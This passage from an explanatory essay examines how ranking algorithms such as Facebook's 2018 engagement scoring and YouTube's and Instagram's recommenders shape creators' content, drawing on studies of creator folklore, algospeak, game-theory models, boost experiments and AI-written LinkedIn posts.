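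The company measured success in points for "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Comments earned the same points whether they were part of a friendly conversation or a quarrel. A post with 1,000 likes would score 1,000, while one with 200 likes and 50 significant comments would score 1,700. Multipliers then adjusted these scores according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

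That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. His example was BuzzFeed's own "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on self-care and animals struggled. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a reason to blame the algorithm, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own data scientists shared the concern and cited his complaint in a memo.

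Political parties said much the same. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team attributed this to the change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and told the researchers that "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

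Outside data supports only part of this. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, found that negative posts were more likely to attract many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before (Washington Post report, carried in Stars and Stripes, 2021). But Civic Platform, one of the two biggest parties, seems to have turned negative before the ranking change, when it lost power in 2015. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

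Neither finding disproves the 80% figure, because Facebook's researchers didn't name the party, and much of the attacking took place on pages the parties didn't officially run. But the findings show why a party's account of its own motives needs checking, since a social media team that has become nastier may prefer to blame Facebook's algorithm rather than an election defeat.

Facebook later weakened some of these incentives. It cut the value of the angry emoji in stages, to zero by October 2020, and in spring 2020 it reduced the weight of predicted reshares for political and health posts. Zuckerberg resisted extending the second change to other subjects if it would reduce engagement, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, told the Washington Post that he hadn't noticed much of an effect.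 His party was good at "emotional messages", he said, and had more followers than any other in Poland.

Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a study of posts by local parties in the United States. In the first half of 2019, Republican parties' posts got twice as many total shares as Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The shift toward Republican posts didn't occur on Twitter, and its timing roughly matched Facebook's change. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, wrote that they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The study counted shares, so Republican posts might have spread further without the parties writing anything differently.

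## How did creators decide what the algorithm wanted?

Neither the people who wrote American parties' Facebook posts nor the researchers who compared those posts could see the ranking algorithm. Creators could see how many people a video or picture had reached, but not why. YouTube and Instagram gave general advice, kept the details secret and changed their systems often. So creators worked from theories, and a wrong theory could change what they made as much as a right one. For example, some misread YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time and changed the length of their videos.

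Cotter (2020), in *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, describes how Instagram influencers formed theories about the algorithm by studying their own metrics, asking each other, reading media coverage and taking training. She argues that platforms largely control what anyone can learn about their algorithms, because they hold the data and limit access to it. When a platform denies a theory, outsiders usually cannot check the denial.

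### Comparing notes

For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), Bishop spent three years studying British beauty vloggers. She followed more than 30 of them online, went to industry events, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine other people in the business, such as talent agents. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories about recommender systems that creators work out by talking to each other and then act on.

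The gossip helped vloggers work out why their views had fallen. The cause might be a dull video or a change at YouTube, and a vlogger couldn't tell which from her own figures. Astrid, who mostly made videos about books, said YouTubers would ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" If everyone was, YouTube had probably changed something, although a seasonal dip in viewing would look the same.

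Vloggers didn't all have access to the same gossip. Successful vloggers had closed Facebook groups. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, sent its members a log of platform changes that creators had noticed but YouTube hadn't confirmed. Membership cost $75 to $500 a year, and many of the vloggers told Bishop they couldn't afford it.

Vloggers also collected data from their fans. In November 2017 Rachel Levin, an American beauty vlogger, asked her Twitter followers for screenshots of their subscription boxes, the page that lists new videos from the channels a person follows. Creators suspected that YouTube had begun to filter this page. Levin received 41 screenshots. They are better evidence than most gossip, because YouTube used to put every new video on that page and a screenshot can show that one is missing. But only keen fans would have replied, so the screenshots can't show how many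 subscribers missed the video.

These theories influenced what people made. Melanie, a popular vlogger, had other interests but started with beauty videos because she had heard that they did well on YouTube. She said that many women she knew had made the same choice. Astrid occasionally made a "what's in my bag" video because that sort got five times as many views as her others.

Gossip also encouraged people to upload more. In January 2016 the vlogger Sophie Eggleton, who had just made many videos in a month, worried on Twitter that she was putting quantity before quality. Another vlogger, Zoe London, reassured her that YouTube's "playbook" mentioned a reward for uploading 15 minutes of content a week. YouTube now tells creators not to worry much about frequency.

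Astrid's figures don't show that the algorithm favoured beauty videos as such. More people may have wanted to watch them, and a recommender that follows viewers' behaviour would then have spread them further. She would have made the same video either way, so she had little reason to find out which explanation was true.

Bishop argues that researchers should treat gossip as evidence of how algorithms work, but it is much stronger evidence of what creators believed. She heard only what vloggers chose to repeat from their closed groups, often with a hedge such as "I feel like". Most of her interviewees had made a full-time living from YouTube, so the interviews can't show how common these practices were among smaller creators.

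Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, argued that YouTube kept white creators visible by recommending them alongside one another, but she had no way to prove it. The vloggers in Bishop's sample who spoke well of the algorithm were often white and middle-class. That fits Victory's theory, but ten interviews can't separate bias in the algorithm from bias among viewers or brands.

### Experts with theories to sell

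In *Algorithmic experts*, Bishop (2020) studied people who turned such theories into a business. She analysed the videos, talks and workshops of two Americans. Matthew Patrick, known as MatPat, had a consulting firm and a gaming channel with 11 million subscribers. Matt Gielen, whom she also interviewed, had co-written a 2016 article on "reverse engineering" YouTube's algorithm and built a consultancy on the article's success. Bishop calls what they sold "algorithmic lore", a story that mixes data with assumptions.

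Some of the lore about the algorithm had a good source. MatPat explained to his viewers the paper in which Google's engineers had described YouTube's watch-time model. Although anyone could read the paper online, he said he had found it by "trawling through the bowels of the Google research website", and another expert claimed that an anonymous informant had sent it to him.

Other advice rested on much less evidence. Gielen published a chart of views against length for hundreds of videos and used it to recommend videos of 10 to 13 minutes. The chart didn't show who made each video or what it was about. His data came from a niche animation channel, and MatPat's examples included channels about gadgets and skateboarding, so a make-up artist could learn little from either. The recommended range also starts at the length where YouTube then allowed extra ad breaks, which gave established channels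 a financial reason to make videos that long. Their videos might have drawn more views at any length.

The experts could have learned more from proper experiments, but these were risky. MatPat wanted to test whether recent subscribers brought more views by asking his subscribers to unsubscribe and sign up again, but he admitted that he had never dared to try it.

Sometimes an expert guessed. At one talk, a woman who ran a science channel asked how to reach more women, because her audience had once been evenly split between men and women and was now 90% male. The expert answered that women weren't as interested in science, which didn't fit the channel's earlier audience.

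Much of the experts' advice matched YouTube's own. Gielen told creators to stick to one subject, and YouTube advised them that "consistency is key". Bishop concludes that the experts presented themselves as YouTube's adversaries while teaching creators to suit its business. That seems right about the effect, though the advice could also have matched YouTube's because it was correct. Bishop studied what the experts taught but didn't measure whether creators followed the advice or whether it worked.

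### The visibility game on Instagram

In early 2016 Instagram announced that it would start ordering people's feeds by what it believed they would care about most. For *Playing the visibility game*, Cotter (2018) read what influencers in closed Facebook groups wrote about the change between September 2017 and January 2018. The groups' members had from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand Instagram followers. Cotter sorted notes and quotations from the groups into themes.

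The influencers called their efforts to understand the algorithm "research", and they could be sceptical. One asked whether anyone in the group worked for Instagram or whether people were repeating a myth. Many ran what they called A/B tests, which generally meant trying two approaches and comparing the results. When its software worked properly, Upworthy had shown its headlines to randomly chosen visitors over the same period. An influencer who tried one set of hashtags on Monday and another on Thursday also changed the day and the picture, so either could have affected the results.

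Creators agreed that Instagram rewarded likes, comments and followers, but disagreed about how to respond. Some thought the algorithm could recognise real relationships, so they replied to comments and tried to post original work. Others thought it was enough to imitate those relationships convincingly. They joined "pods", private groups whose members liked and commented on each other's new posts. Some pods set a minimum number of words so that the comments would look real to the algorithm. Another tactic was to follow many people and later unfollow those who didn't follow back.

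Cotter concludes that algorithms limit what creators do without determining it. Influencers who faced the same algorithm chose different tactics, depending partly on whether they cared more about authenticity or about enterprise. The posts support this, but they don't show which group understood the algorithm better or how many people followed their advice. Cotter also didn't analyse the pictures, so one influencer's complaint that fear of the algorithm had left everyone posting "the same 5 unoriginal images" is only one person's impression.

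Creators elsewhere also ask their audiences for comments because they believe platforms promote posts that get more of them, according to earlier research cited in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026). This belief was well founded on Facebook, whose 2018 scoring favoured comments over likes.

Shim and Jhaver tested whether such beliefs guide what creators do. They asked 584 creators to imagine a post with about 100 comments, ten of which belittled their gender, race, religion or another part of their identity. The creators then rated three responses from 1 to 7.

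| Response | Expected help from the algorithm | Expected emotional safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 4.58 | 3.66 |
| Ignore | 4.23 | 4.65 |
| Delete | 4.05 | 5.03 |

On average, the creators also thought that the hostile comments would slightly increase a post's reach. But once Shim and Jhaver accounted for emotional safety and public image, beliefs about the algorithm didn't predict whether creators said they would reply to, ignore or delete the comments. Creators can evidently hold a theory about the algorithm without acting on it, at least when acting on it means arguing with people who insult them. However, the beliefs were mild and the comments were hypothetical, and a creator whose income had just dropped might respond differently.

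### Is it cheating?

Technology companies often call tactics like pods "gaming the system" and cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret. They have a reasonable case. Instagram uses likes and comments as a sign that people enjoy a post, but pod members comment to get comments back. The algorithm then promotes a post that few people may have liked, and a brand that pays the influencer reaches a smaller real audience than it expected. Some influencers agreed with the companies, and one called the practice fraud.

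Cotter objects that the phrase puts all the blame on users and makes the platform look uninvolved. Instagram decided what to reward, wrote the terms of use and could change either whenever it liked. She prefers "playing the visibility game", with Instagram as the game's master. The influencers she observed mostly played by the written rules, though "not always by the spirit of the rules". Few still recommended automated accounts, which Instagram had banned, and one defended pods by saying they weren't against the terms of use "yet".

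Cotter's view fits some cases better than others. In 2011 and 2012, women known as the Reply Girls drew millions of views on YouTube with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many users called this spam, and YouTube soon began to favour watch time over clicks. Bishop reports that MatPat used the episode to teach creators where optimisation ends and spam begins, and she thinks the lesson depended on a moral judgement about women using their sexuality. The clicks were genuine, and YouTube had chosen to reward clicks. The thumbnails may have disappointed viewers, but so did many others that weren't called spam.

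Pods are harder to defend, because their members deliberately gave the algorithm false information about what people liked. But Instagram's secrecy made it hard for even an honest influencer to know what it would punish. Some stopped using the same hashtags on every post for fear of a "shadowban", in which a platform supposedly hides someone's posts without telling them. Others in the groups doubted that shadowbans existed and thought those posts had just done badly.

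### Words that creators stopped using

Fear of hidden penalties also changed creators' vocabulary. Many replace "kill" with "unalive" because they think platforms hide or remove videos that contain certain words. Language Log's *Algospeak* quotes a 2022 Washington Post article with other examples, such as "SA" for sexual assault and "spicy eggplant" for vibrator. This coded language has since spread offline. The linguist Adam Aleksic told Illinois Public Media's *From cool to selfie to slay* that a Seattle museum had written that the singer Kurt Cobain "unalived himself".

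People disagree about whether platforms penalize particular words. Aleksic said in Reuters' *Algospeak* that TikTok suppresses the word "kill". In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), YouTube said it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also denied having one.

Platforms have suppressed some posts. BBC News describes leaked documents from 2019 in which TikTok told moderators to suppress videos by users who were "ugly", poor or disabled, and notes that Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. Neither case involved a list of words, but both give creators a reason to distrust platforms' denials. University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) reports that people from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression on TikTok. It adds that there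 are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, so outsiders can't easily check whether those groups' posts are suppressed more often.

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured how often creators changed their words and compared the changes with what the rules were supposed to be. Zhao collected 200,913 Chinese videos summarising films from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He used software to find captions in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters. The study didn't directly test whether changing words affected how many people saw a video. A direct test would post the same video from many similar accounts, half with "kill" and half with "unalive", and compare how many people saw each version.

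About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos had altered words. Words about killing were altered most often, in 5.5% of their appearances. Creators also altered words such as "first" and "most", apparently because Chinese law bans absolute claims in advertising. Mentioning the first victim in a film summary isn't an advertising claim, so creators seem to have applied the rule to cases it didn't cover.

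Zhao also ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky language. Together, the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, along with thousands of words that creators had left alone. Creators and the companies selling them advice evidently disagreed about which words were forbidden.

Douyin's vice-president has said that its word restrictions apply only to online selling, and called it a rumour that people have to write the code word "mi" instead of "money". Douyin has also claimed that it can detect disguised sensitive words. If both statements are true, disguising a word is either unnecessary or useless, yet creators kept doing it. Zhao concludes that their beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate. His data support the claim that beliefs matter, but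 he couldn't observe Douyin's moderation, so he can't show that the creators were wrong.

An algorithm influences creators through what they think it does. A rumour can change thousands of captions even if the software hasn't changed, and a real change in ranking may not affect what creators post until they notice it. When creators say they did something "for the algorithm", that is good evidence of their motives but poor evidence of how the algorithm works.

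A mistaken belief can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In August 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, many people posted about a "music festival" as code for the protests because they thought platforms were hiding news of them. Aleksic told his followers there was no evidence of this. He thought viewers engaged with the coded videos because they enjoyed being in on the secret, and that this engagement spread those videos further than plain ones. People then took the difference as proof of censorship. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a left-wing activist who posted one of the videos, told BBC News she had "no clue" whether the code made any difference.

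## Would creators have written this way without ranking algorithms?

The British vlogger Astrid got five times as many views on her "what's in my bag" videos as on her others, and she could have had three reasons to make another. Her viewers may have liked those videos best. She may have wanted the money that more views bring. Or YouTube's recommender may have spread them further than their popularity alone would have.

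The three explanations imply different things about what Astrid would have made without ranking algorithms. If she was following her audience's taste, she would have made the same video for a site that listed everything by date, as long as she could see how many people watched. If money was her motive, she would have made it for any site that paid by the view. She would have made something else only if ranking itself was behind her choice.

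### Why taste, pay and ranking are hard to tell apart

Astrid sees only her total views. Because YouTube's recommender learns from what people watch, a fivefold gap could come from a strong viewer preference or from a mild one that the recommender amplified.

Viewers adapt to algorithms too, so what they watch and like is an imperfect measure of their taste. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 750 people listen to songs on it. They told some participants that the player learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long people listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described steering their recommendations on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid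 getting too many similar ones. A musician whose song they ignored for that reason couldn't tell that they liked it.

Creators' income is also tied to ranking. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a forecast that American social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored posts, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate marketing. Sponsors pay for an audience, and ranking strongly affects its size, so even a creator who cares only about sponsorship has good reason to optimise for the algorithm.

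Researchers have isolated the effects of audience taste and pay in special cases. Upworthy's headline tests involved no ranking algorithm, and two studies, one by Kerkhof and one by Sun and Zhu, examined changes in how creators could earn advertising money. No test isolates the effect of ranking as cleanly, so the case for its influence has to rely on history, theory and experiments that come close.

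### Writing for sales before ranking algorithms

Writers chased audiences long before software ranked their work, as Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* recounts. For about 300 years after Gutenberg's printing press, chapbooks (small booklets) and broadside ballads (songs printed on a single sheet) carried news, satire and stories to places in Britain that expensive books seldom reached. They cost pennies, and people tacked them to alehouse walls and sang them to those who couldn't read. In the early 1700s, poor writers around London's Grub Street produced "whatever sold", including pamphlets, political tracts and sensational stories. Samuel Johnson, who had made his early living among such writers, gave "grubstreet" the sense of "mean production" in his 1755 dictionary. But Daniel Defoe, Eliza Haywood and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market, so not all of its output was rubbish.

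Freelance writers have long been paid by the word, which also rewards length, though an editor who sets the word count removes most of the temptation to pad.

These precedents show that people will produce cheap, sensational and formulaic writing without ranking algorithms, as long as it finds buyers. The precedents explain some online habits better than others. A Grub Street printer would have understood a shocked face on a thumbnail or a headline that holds back the answer, since both work on a person who is deciding whether to look. He would have had no reason to write the food writer Sean Bromilow's subheading "Are cucamelons a GMO?", which makes most sense as an attempt to match what people type into a search engine. YouTube's advertising rule explains videos that run just past ten minutes better than taste or ranking does.

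### What ranking algorithms added

A ballad printer knew whether each ballad sold, but he couldn't see how many people had glanced at it and walked on, or at which verse they lost interest. YouTube gives creators the equivalent figures, often within hours, so they can change a title or rethink an opening while they still remember why they chose it.

Everyone in the alehouse also heard the same song, whereas the YouTube system that Google's engineers described in 2016 scored candidate videos separately for each viewer. This targeting can favour variety. A ballad about repairing boats would have sold badly on most streets, but a recommender can show a video on the same subject to a few thousand boat owners around the world.

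A ranking rule can change in a day, much faster than public taste usually does. The creator who could no longer pay his mortgage after YouTube switched to watch time lost his income because of the new rule, not because viewers suddenly lost interest in his videos.

A pamphleteer rejected by one London bookseller could try another. Someone who does badly under YouTube's ranking can also go elsewhere, but will probably have to leave most of their subscribers behind. Booksellers each guessed what would sell, so they would at least have made different mistakes, whereas a change in YouTube's ranking can push the millions of channels that depend on it in the same direction at once.

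### Two creators and two subjects

Economists and computer scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out how creators might respond to a ranking rule. In a small example, two creators each pick subject X or subject Y. Each of 100 viewers watches only the subject they prefer, and creators who pick the same subject split its viewers equally.

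| | 60 prefer X, 40 prefer Y | 70 prefer X, 30 prefer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both creators pick X | 30 viewers each | 35 viewers each |
| One picks X, the other Y | 60 and 40 | 70 and 30 |

Suppose two creators each choose between X and Y, and each of 100 viewers watches only the one they prefer. If 60 viewers prefer X and both creators choose it, each gets 30 viewers. Either could get 40 by moving to Y, so they split up. If 70 viewers prefer X, moving to Y would cut a creator's audience from 35 to 30, so both stay with X and neither serves the 30 viewers who prefer Y. Both creators choose X whenever more than two-thirds of the viewers prefer it.

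Creators can crowd into making the same thing without a ranking algorithm. Two newspapers in one town would have the same incentive, and the economist Harold Hotelling published a related model of competition in 1929. The crowding disappears when there are more creators. If 70 viewers want X and 30 want Y, seven of ten creators can make X and three can make Y. Each then has ten viewers, and nobody gains by switching.

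The example assumes that viewers see only the subject they prefer. Real ranking algorithms match people and videos less exactly, partly because engineers add some randomness, called exploration, to find out what else people might like. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies how this affects what creators make. In its model, a video that suits a viewer better has a higher chance of reaching that viewer, and a setting called the temperature controls how much higher. At a low temperature the viewer nearly always sees the best match, while at a high one every video has a similar chance of being shown.

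A simplified version of their model shows why the setting matters. Suppose there are three creators and 100 viewers, of whom 60 prefer X and 40 prefer Y. The platform shows each viewer one video. If all three creators make X, each gets a third of the viewers. The table shows what happens if one of them switches to Y.

| | A matching video is 10 times as likely to appear | A matching video is twice as likely to appear |
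|---|---|---|
| Y-viewers who see the new Y video | 40 × 10/12 = 33.3 | 40 × 2/4 = 20 |
| X-viewers who see it | 60 × 1/21 = 2.9 | 60 × 1/5 = 12 |
| Total after switching to Y | 36.2 | 32 |
| Total from staying with X | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Switching to Y benefits a creator only when matching is precise, because with loose matching half of the people who prefer Y would see a video about X anyway. Precise matching therefore leads to a video made for the people who prefer Y.

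Hron and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough exploration, if all creators aim at the average viewer, each would gain almost nothing by doing anything else. In simulations based on real data about films and music, creators bunched together at the highest level of exploration. Exploration may give niche creators more exposure, but it also makes it harder for them to reach the particular people who would like their work. With too little exploration, there can be no stable arrangement, and creators keep changing what they make.

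This model holds viewers' tastes and the reward for each view fixed, so changing the ranking rule is enough to decide whether anyone makes Y. This is the clearest theoretical reason to think that ranking matters separately from taste and pay. However, Hron and colleagues assume that creators know what viewers like, are equally skilled and can place their work exactly where they want it. In practice, Instagram influencers couldn't agree on whether shadowbans existed. The model shows that ranking can change what people make, but not how much of the online style came about this way.

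In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024), Yao, Liao and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, instead fix each creator's subject and let creators choose how much to post. They find that precise matching pleases viewers immediately but gives creators less reason to post. If a viewer already sees one creator's posts nine times out of ten, neither that creator nor a rival gains much by posting more. Exploration may therefore lead to more posts in this model and more similar posts in the other. Neither model lets creators choose both how much to post and what to post about.

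### What a platform would choose to reward

Hron and colleagues take the ranking rule as given, while Chen and colleagues work out which rule would be most profitable for a platform funded by advertising. In their model, the platform can use viewers' attention to show ads or to show a creator's work, which encourages that creator to put in more effort. The most profitable rule sometimes recommends work that isn't worth the viewer's time, because the exposure motivates its creators.

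The same rule produces what Chen and colleagues call an "attention cliff", where creators below a certain level of ability get no viewers and those just above it get a substantial number. A little attention would bring only a little effort, so the resulting content would hardly be worth showing. Subjects with small audiences are most affected, because only very able creators are worth supporting there, and some subjects may disappear from the platform. When the platform can also pay creators, it may reward the less able ones only with exposure and use money to get more from the most able.

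A platform that followed this rule wouldn't simply reflect its viewers' taste, even if it knew that taste exactly. But Chen and colleagues give each creator one fixed subject, so a subject can die out in their model but a creator can't abandon it for a more popular one. The model also describes the most profitable choice for a platform, and the paper includes no data showing that any real platform ranks this way.

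### Do creators respond to attention?

All these models assume that creators care how much attention they get. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) tested this on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter randomly chose a third of them and multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16 for two weeks. The boosted users received 724 likes, retweets and replies on average, compared with 269 for the rest. The median was eight in both groups, so a minority of users got most of the extra attention.

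In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users wrote 38.9 tweets on average and the others 38.3, a difference of 1.7%. Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated that one more like, retweet or reply would lead the average user to spend about eight more seconds on Twitter over two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend more than two additional minutes. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. A simpler calculation from the same data gives an average of under one second, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

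Small video makers responded a little more strongly. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed a 2022 experiment in which a large Asian short-video platform gave a higher ranking to some creators with fewer than a thousand followers. These creators got 266% more exposure than the control group and made 5.9% more videos, with no loss of quality. In a separate experiment, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from some viewers' recommendations, and those viewers watched 0.33% more. So showing small creators' work slightly reduces viewing but encourages those creators to make more, which is roughly the trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe.

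The response was much larger when human editors directed the attention. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, worked with Behance, Adobe's site where artists share their portfolios. Behance's curators had already judged work by 3,625 people good enough to feature. Huang and Narayanan randomly chose 329 of them to have a project featured in August or September 2015, and another 329 to wait until later.

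Featured artists got 43% more views in the first week and still had 25% more in the fourth. They posted about twice as many projects as usual in the first week, but after that there was no clear difference. Perhaps they got used to the attention. Huang and Narayanan could also see how long 138 people spent using Adobe's design software. That time rose by 28% in the first week, although the evidence is weak with so few people. This suggests the artists were making new work as well as uploading old work. The effect was clear only among the half of the artists who had received fewer likes in the past. On the short-video platform, by contrast, the more popular of the small creators responded most.

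Srinivasan (2023) tried to draw a general curve relating the attention people receive to the number of posts they supply. *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, by Munger, one of the researchers behind the Upworthy archive, quotes two of Srinivasan's results from Reddit. People who went viral posted 183% more per day for the next month, and adding three comments led people to post 15% more. Munger calls such numbers "essentially meaningless", because platforms change quickly and a "post" is a much less stable unit than a dollar. The results range from 1.7% more posts to 183% more, which supports Munger's objection to relying on any single figure. But in all of these studies, people who got more attention posted more.

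These studies are about quantity, but two other randomised experiments tested whether people repeat whatever won them attention, with opposite results. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, a field experiment on Reddit, researchers anonymously gave awards to posts by 905 people, who then posted more often and wrote longer posts that were more similar to their earlier ones. *Novelty in Content Creation* reports that award-winning creators on a digital art network made work that differed more from both the winning piece and their own past work. The results may differ because artists want a varied portfolio while Reddit users want another popular post, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

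None of this shows how creators would respond to a different ranking rule. Twitter boosted everything a chosen user wrote, regardless of content, so the boost gave nobody a reason to write differently. An experiment by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues comes closer. It changed the rule by removing some very popular creators from the recommendations that one group of users saw. Yao and colleagues summarise the result as showing that recommending popular creators increases viewing but can reduce how much content people make. However, the experiment measured the amount of content, not its style.

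Hron and colleagues explain why better tests are rare. A platform can't easily rank half of its creators by one rule and half by another, because they compete for the same viewers. Creators also take time to adapt, so a short test may end before they change anything.

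## What does generative AI change about optimising for algorithms?

Creators adapt slowly to a ranking rule partly because making something new takes time, and generative AI cuts that time sharply. Zou and Xu (2026) write in *After One-Click Video* that their production team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video built on motion graphics. Since autumn 2026, a language model has written a program that draws every frame, and the team can make three to five videos a day with Zou checking each one. The team could make twenty if it dropped the quality checks and cared only about looks.

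| | Before generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who composes the words | A person, sometimes under a title that software chose | A model, with or without a person's edits |
| Who chooses the goal | The creator or publisher, with an eye on the platform's rules | Usually the same people |
| Cost of an article | $17.66 at Demand Media | A few cents, plus any human checking |
| Number of versions | At least 25 headlines per story at Upworthy, about four of them tested | As many as the creator cares to post |
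| Has the maker read it? | Yes, by writing it | Only if they choose to |

Upworthy's tests and YouTube's recommender picked among things that people had already made. Publishers can also use a language model to write the drafts, so a headline can reach readers without anyone having thought of it. Demand Media used software to choose subjects and freelancers to write the articles, and a publisher can now automate both steps.

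Of the $17.66 that Demand Media spent on its butterfly article, $15 went to the writer. A topic that would earn $5 in advertising wasn't worth commissioning at that cost, but it would be worth publishing if the draft were nearly free. The copy editor's $2.50 would then be most of the cost, so a publisher would have more reason to skip the check. Nicholas Spangler skimped on research for his Demand Media articles, but he still had to know what was in them. Zou and Xu's team could make four to seven times as many videos if it skipped its checks.

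Someone with an AI tool can also post every version of a draft and see what catches on, whereas Upworthy's staff threw out most of their headlines before any reader saw one. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, call this "brute forcing" the algorithm, a phrase they take from the news site 404 Media. In June 2025 they examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and over 80% of those came from accounts that specialised in posting AI material automatically. Instagram's results included only 13 posts with AI imagery. The team searched for a few days and chose the hashtags itself, so these figures don't describe either platform as a whole.

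Zou and Xu work out what a flood of cheap videos could do to a recommender that tests each new video on a small audience and promotes the ones that do well. Suppose it promotes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 50 of 1,000 new videos are good, it promotes 45 good videos and 95 mediocre ones, so about a third of promoted videos are good. If the number of mediocre videos rises tenfold, it promotes 950 of them alongside the same 45 good ones. Fewer than 5% of promoted videos are then good, although the test is as accurate as before. The platform also needs nearly ten times as much viewing time for testing, or has to test each video less. Zou and Xu chose these numbers for illustration and have no platform data. Their example also leaves out a channel's past record, which real recommenders can use.

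### What the LinkedIn study found

Easily produced text is only useful for optimisation if people respond to it. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (November 2026), Wu, Ng and colleagues examined 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 people. The posts were at least 50 words long and dated from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector called EditLens scored each post from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (generated by AI), and the average was 0.504.

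People who use AI heavily differ from people who don't, so the main analysis compared each post with others by the same author. It covered 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had posted at least twice. A post that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments). The median post in the collection had 76 reactions and comments, so the gain is about one more.

Wu and colleagues then asked how far ten ordinary features of the posts could account for this link.

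| Feature | In a post that scores 0.1 higher | How the feature relates to engagement | Share of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% more words | 24% more for a post twice as long | 59.9% |
| A web link | 11.9% less likely | 17% less for a post with a link | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | Requests more likely, closing questions less | More for requests, less for questions | 4.8% |
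| Bullets, emoji and hashtags | More bullets and emoji, fewer hashtags | Slightly less | −3.2% |
| Positive tone | Slightly less positive | More for positive posts | −3.1% |

The shares add up to 92.4%, and the largest comes from extra length. If a post twice as long gets 24% more engagement, one that is 3% longer gets about 0.9% more ($1.03^{0.31} \approx 1.009$), which is roughly 60% of the 1.5%. Once the analysis allowed for all ten features, the AI score had no clear remaining link with engagement. It still had a small link with comments, since the features accounted for only 72.4% of that link.

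So the posts that did better had features that creators were already using to get attention, such as extra length and requests for comments. An author could have written a longer post without a link in 2015, and AI mainly makes that easier. Wu and colleagues point out that companies train models partly on social media posts and then adjust them towards answers people prefer, so a model might add popular features even if its user never thinks about ranking, but they can't test this with their data.

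The study also doesn't show that AI caused the extra engagement. Comparing posts by the same person controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between posts. For example, someone may use a chatbot to polish a long post announcing a new job and get many congratulations, then share a news link the next day with two plain sentences. The announcement would have got more engagement than the link even without the chatbot.

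The detector, EditLens, is another weakness. Wu and colleagues used it to score posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT. Those posts averaged 0.390, and EditLens put 6.56% of them in its highest class, AI-generated. If it tends to give higher scores to long human posts without links, some of the 1.5% would appear even if nobody used AI. Higher-scoring recent posts contained more of the surface marks that people associate with AI, which is some support for the detector. Running the engagement comparison on the older posts would be a better test.

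Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 people over time. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history, while those whose score fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4% less. The first group also posted 10.7% more often, but the second group posted 4.5% more often too, so AI probably doesn't explain all of the first group's increase in posting. More engagement also doesn't mean better posts. LinkedIn recently gave users a way to report low-quality, mass-produced AI material, commonly called "AI slop".

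### How much new writing is AI-generated?

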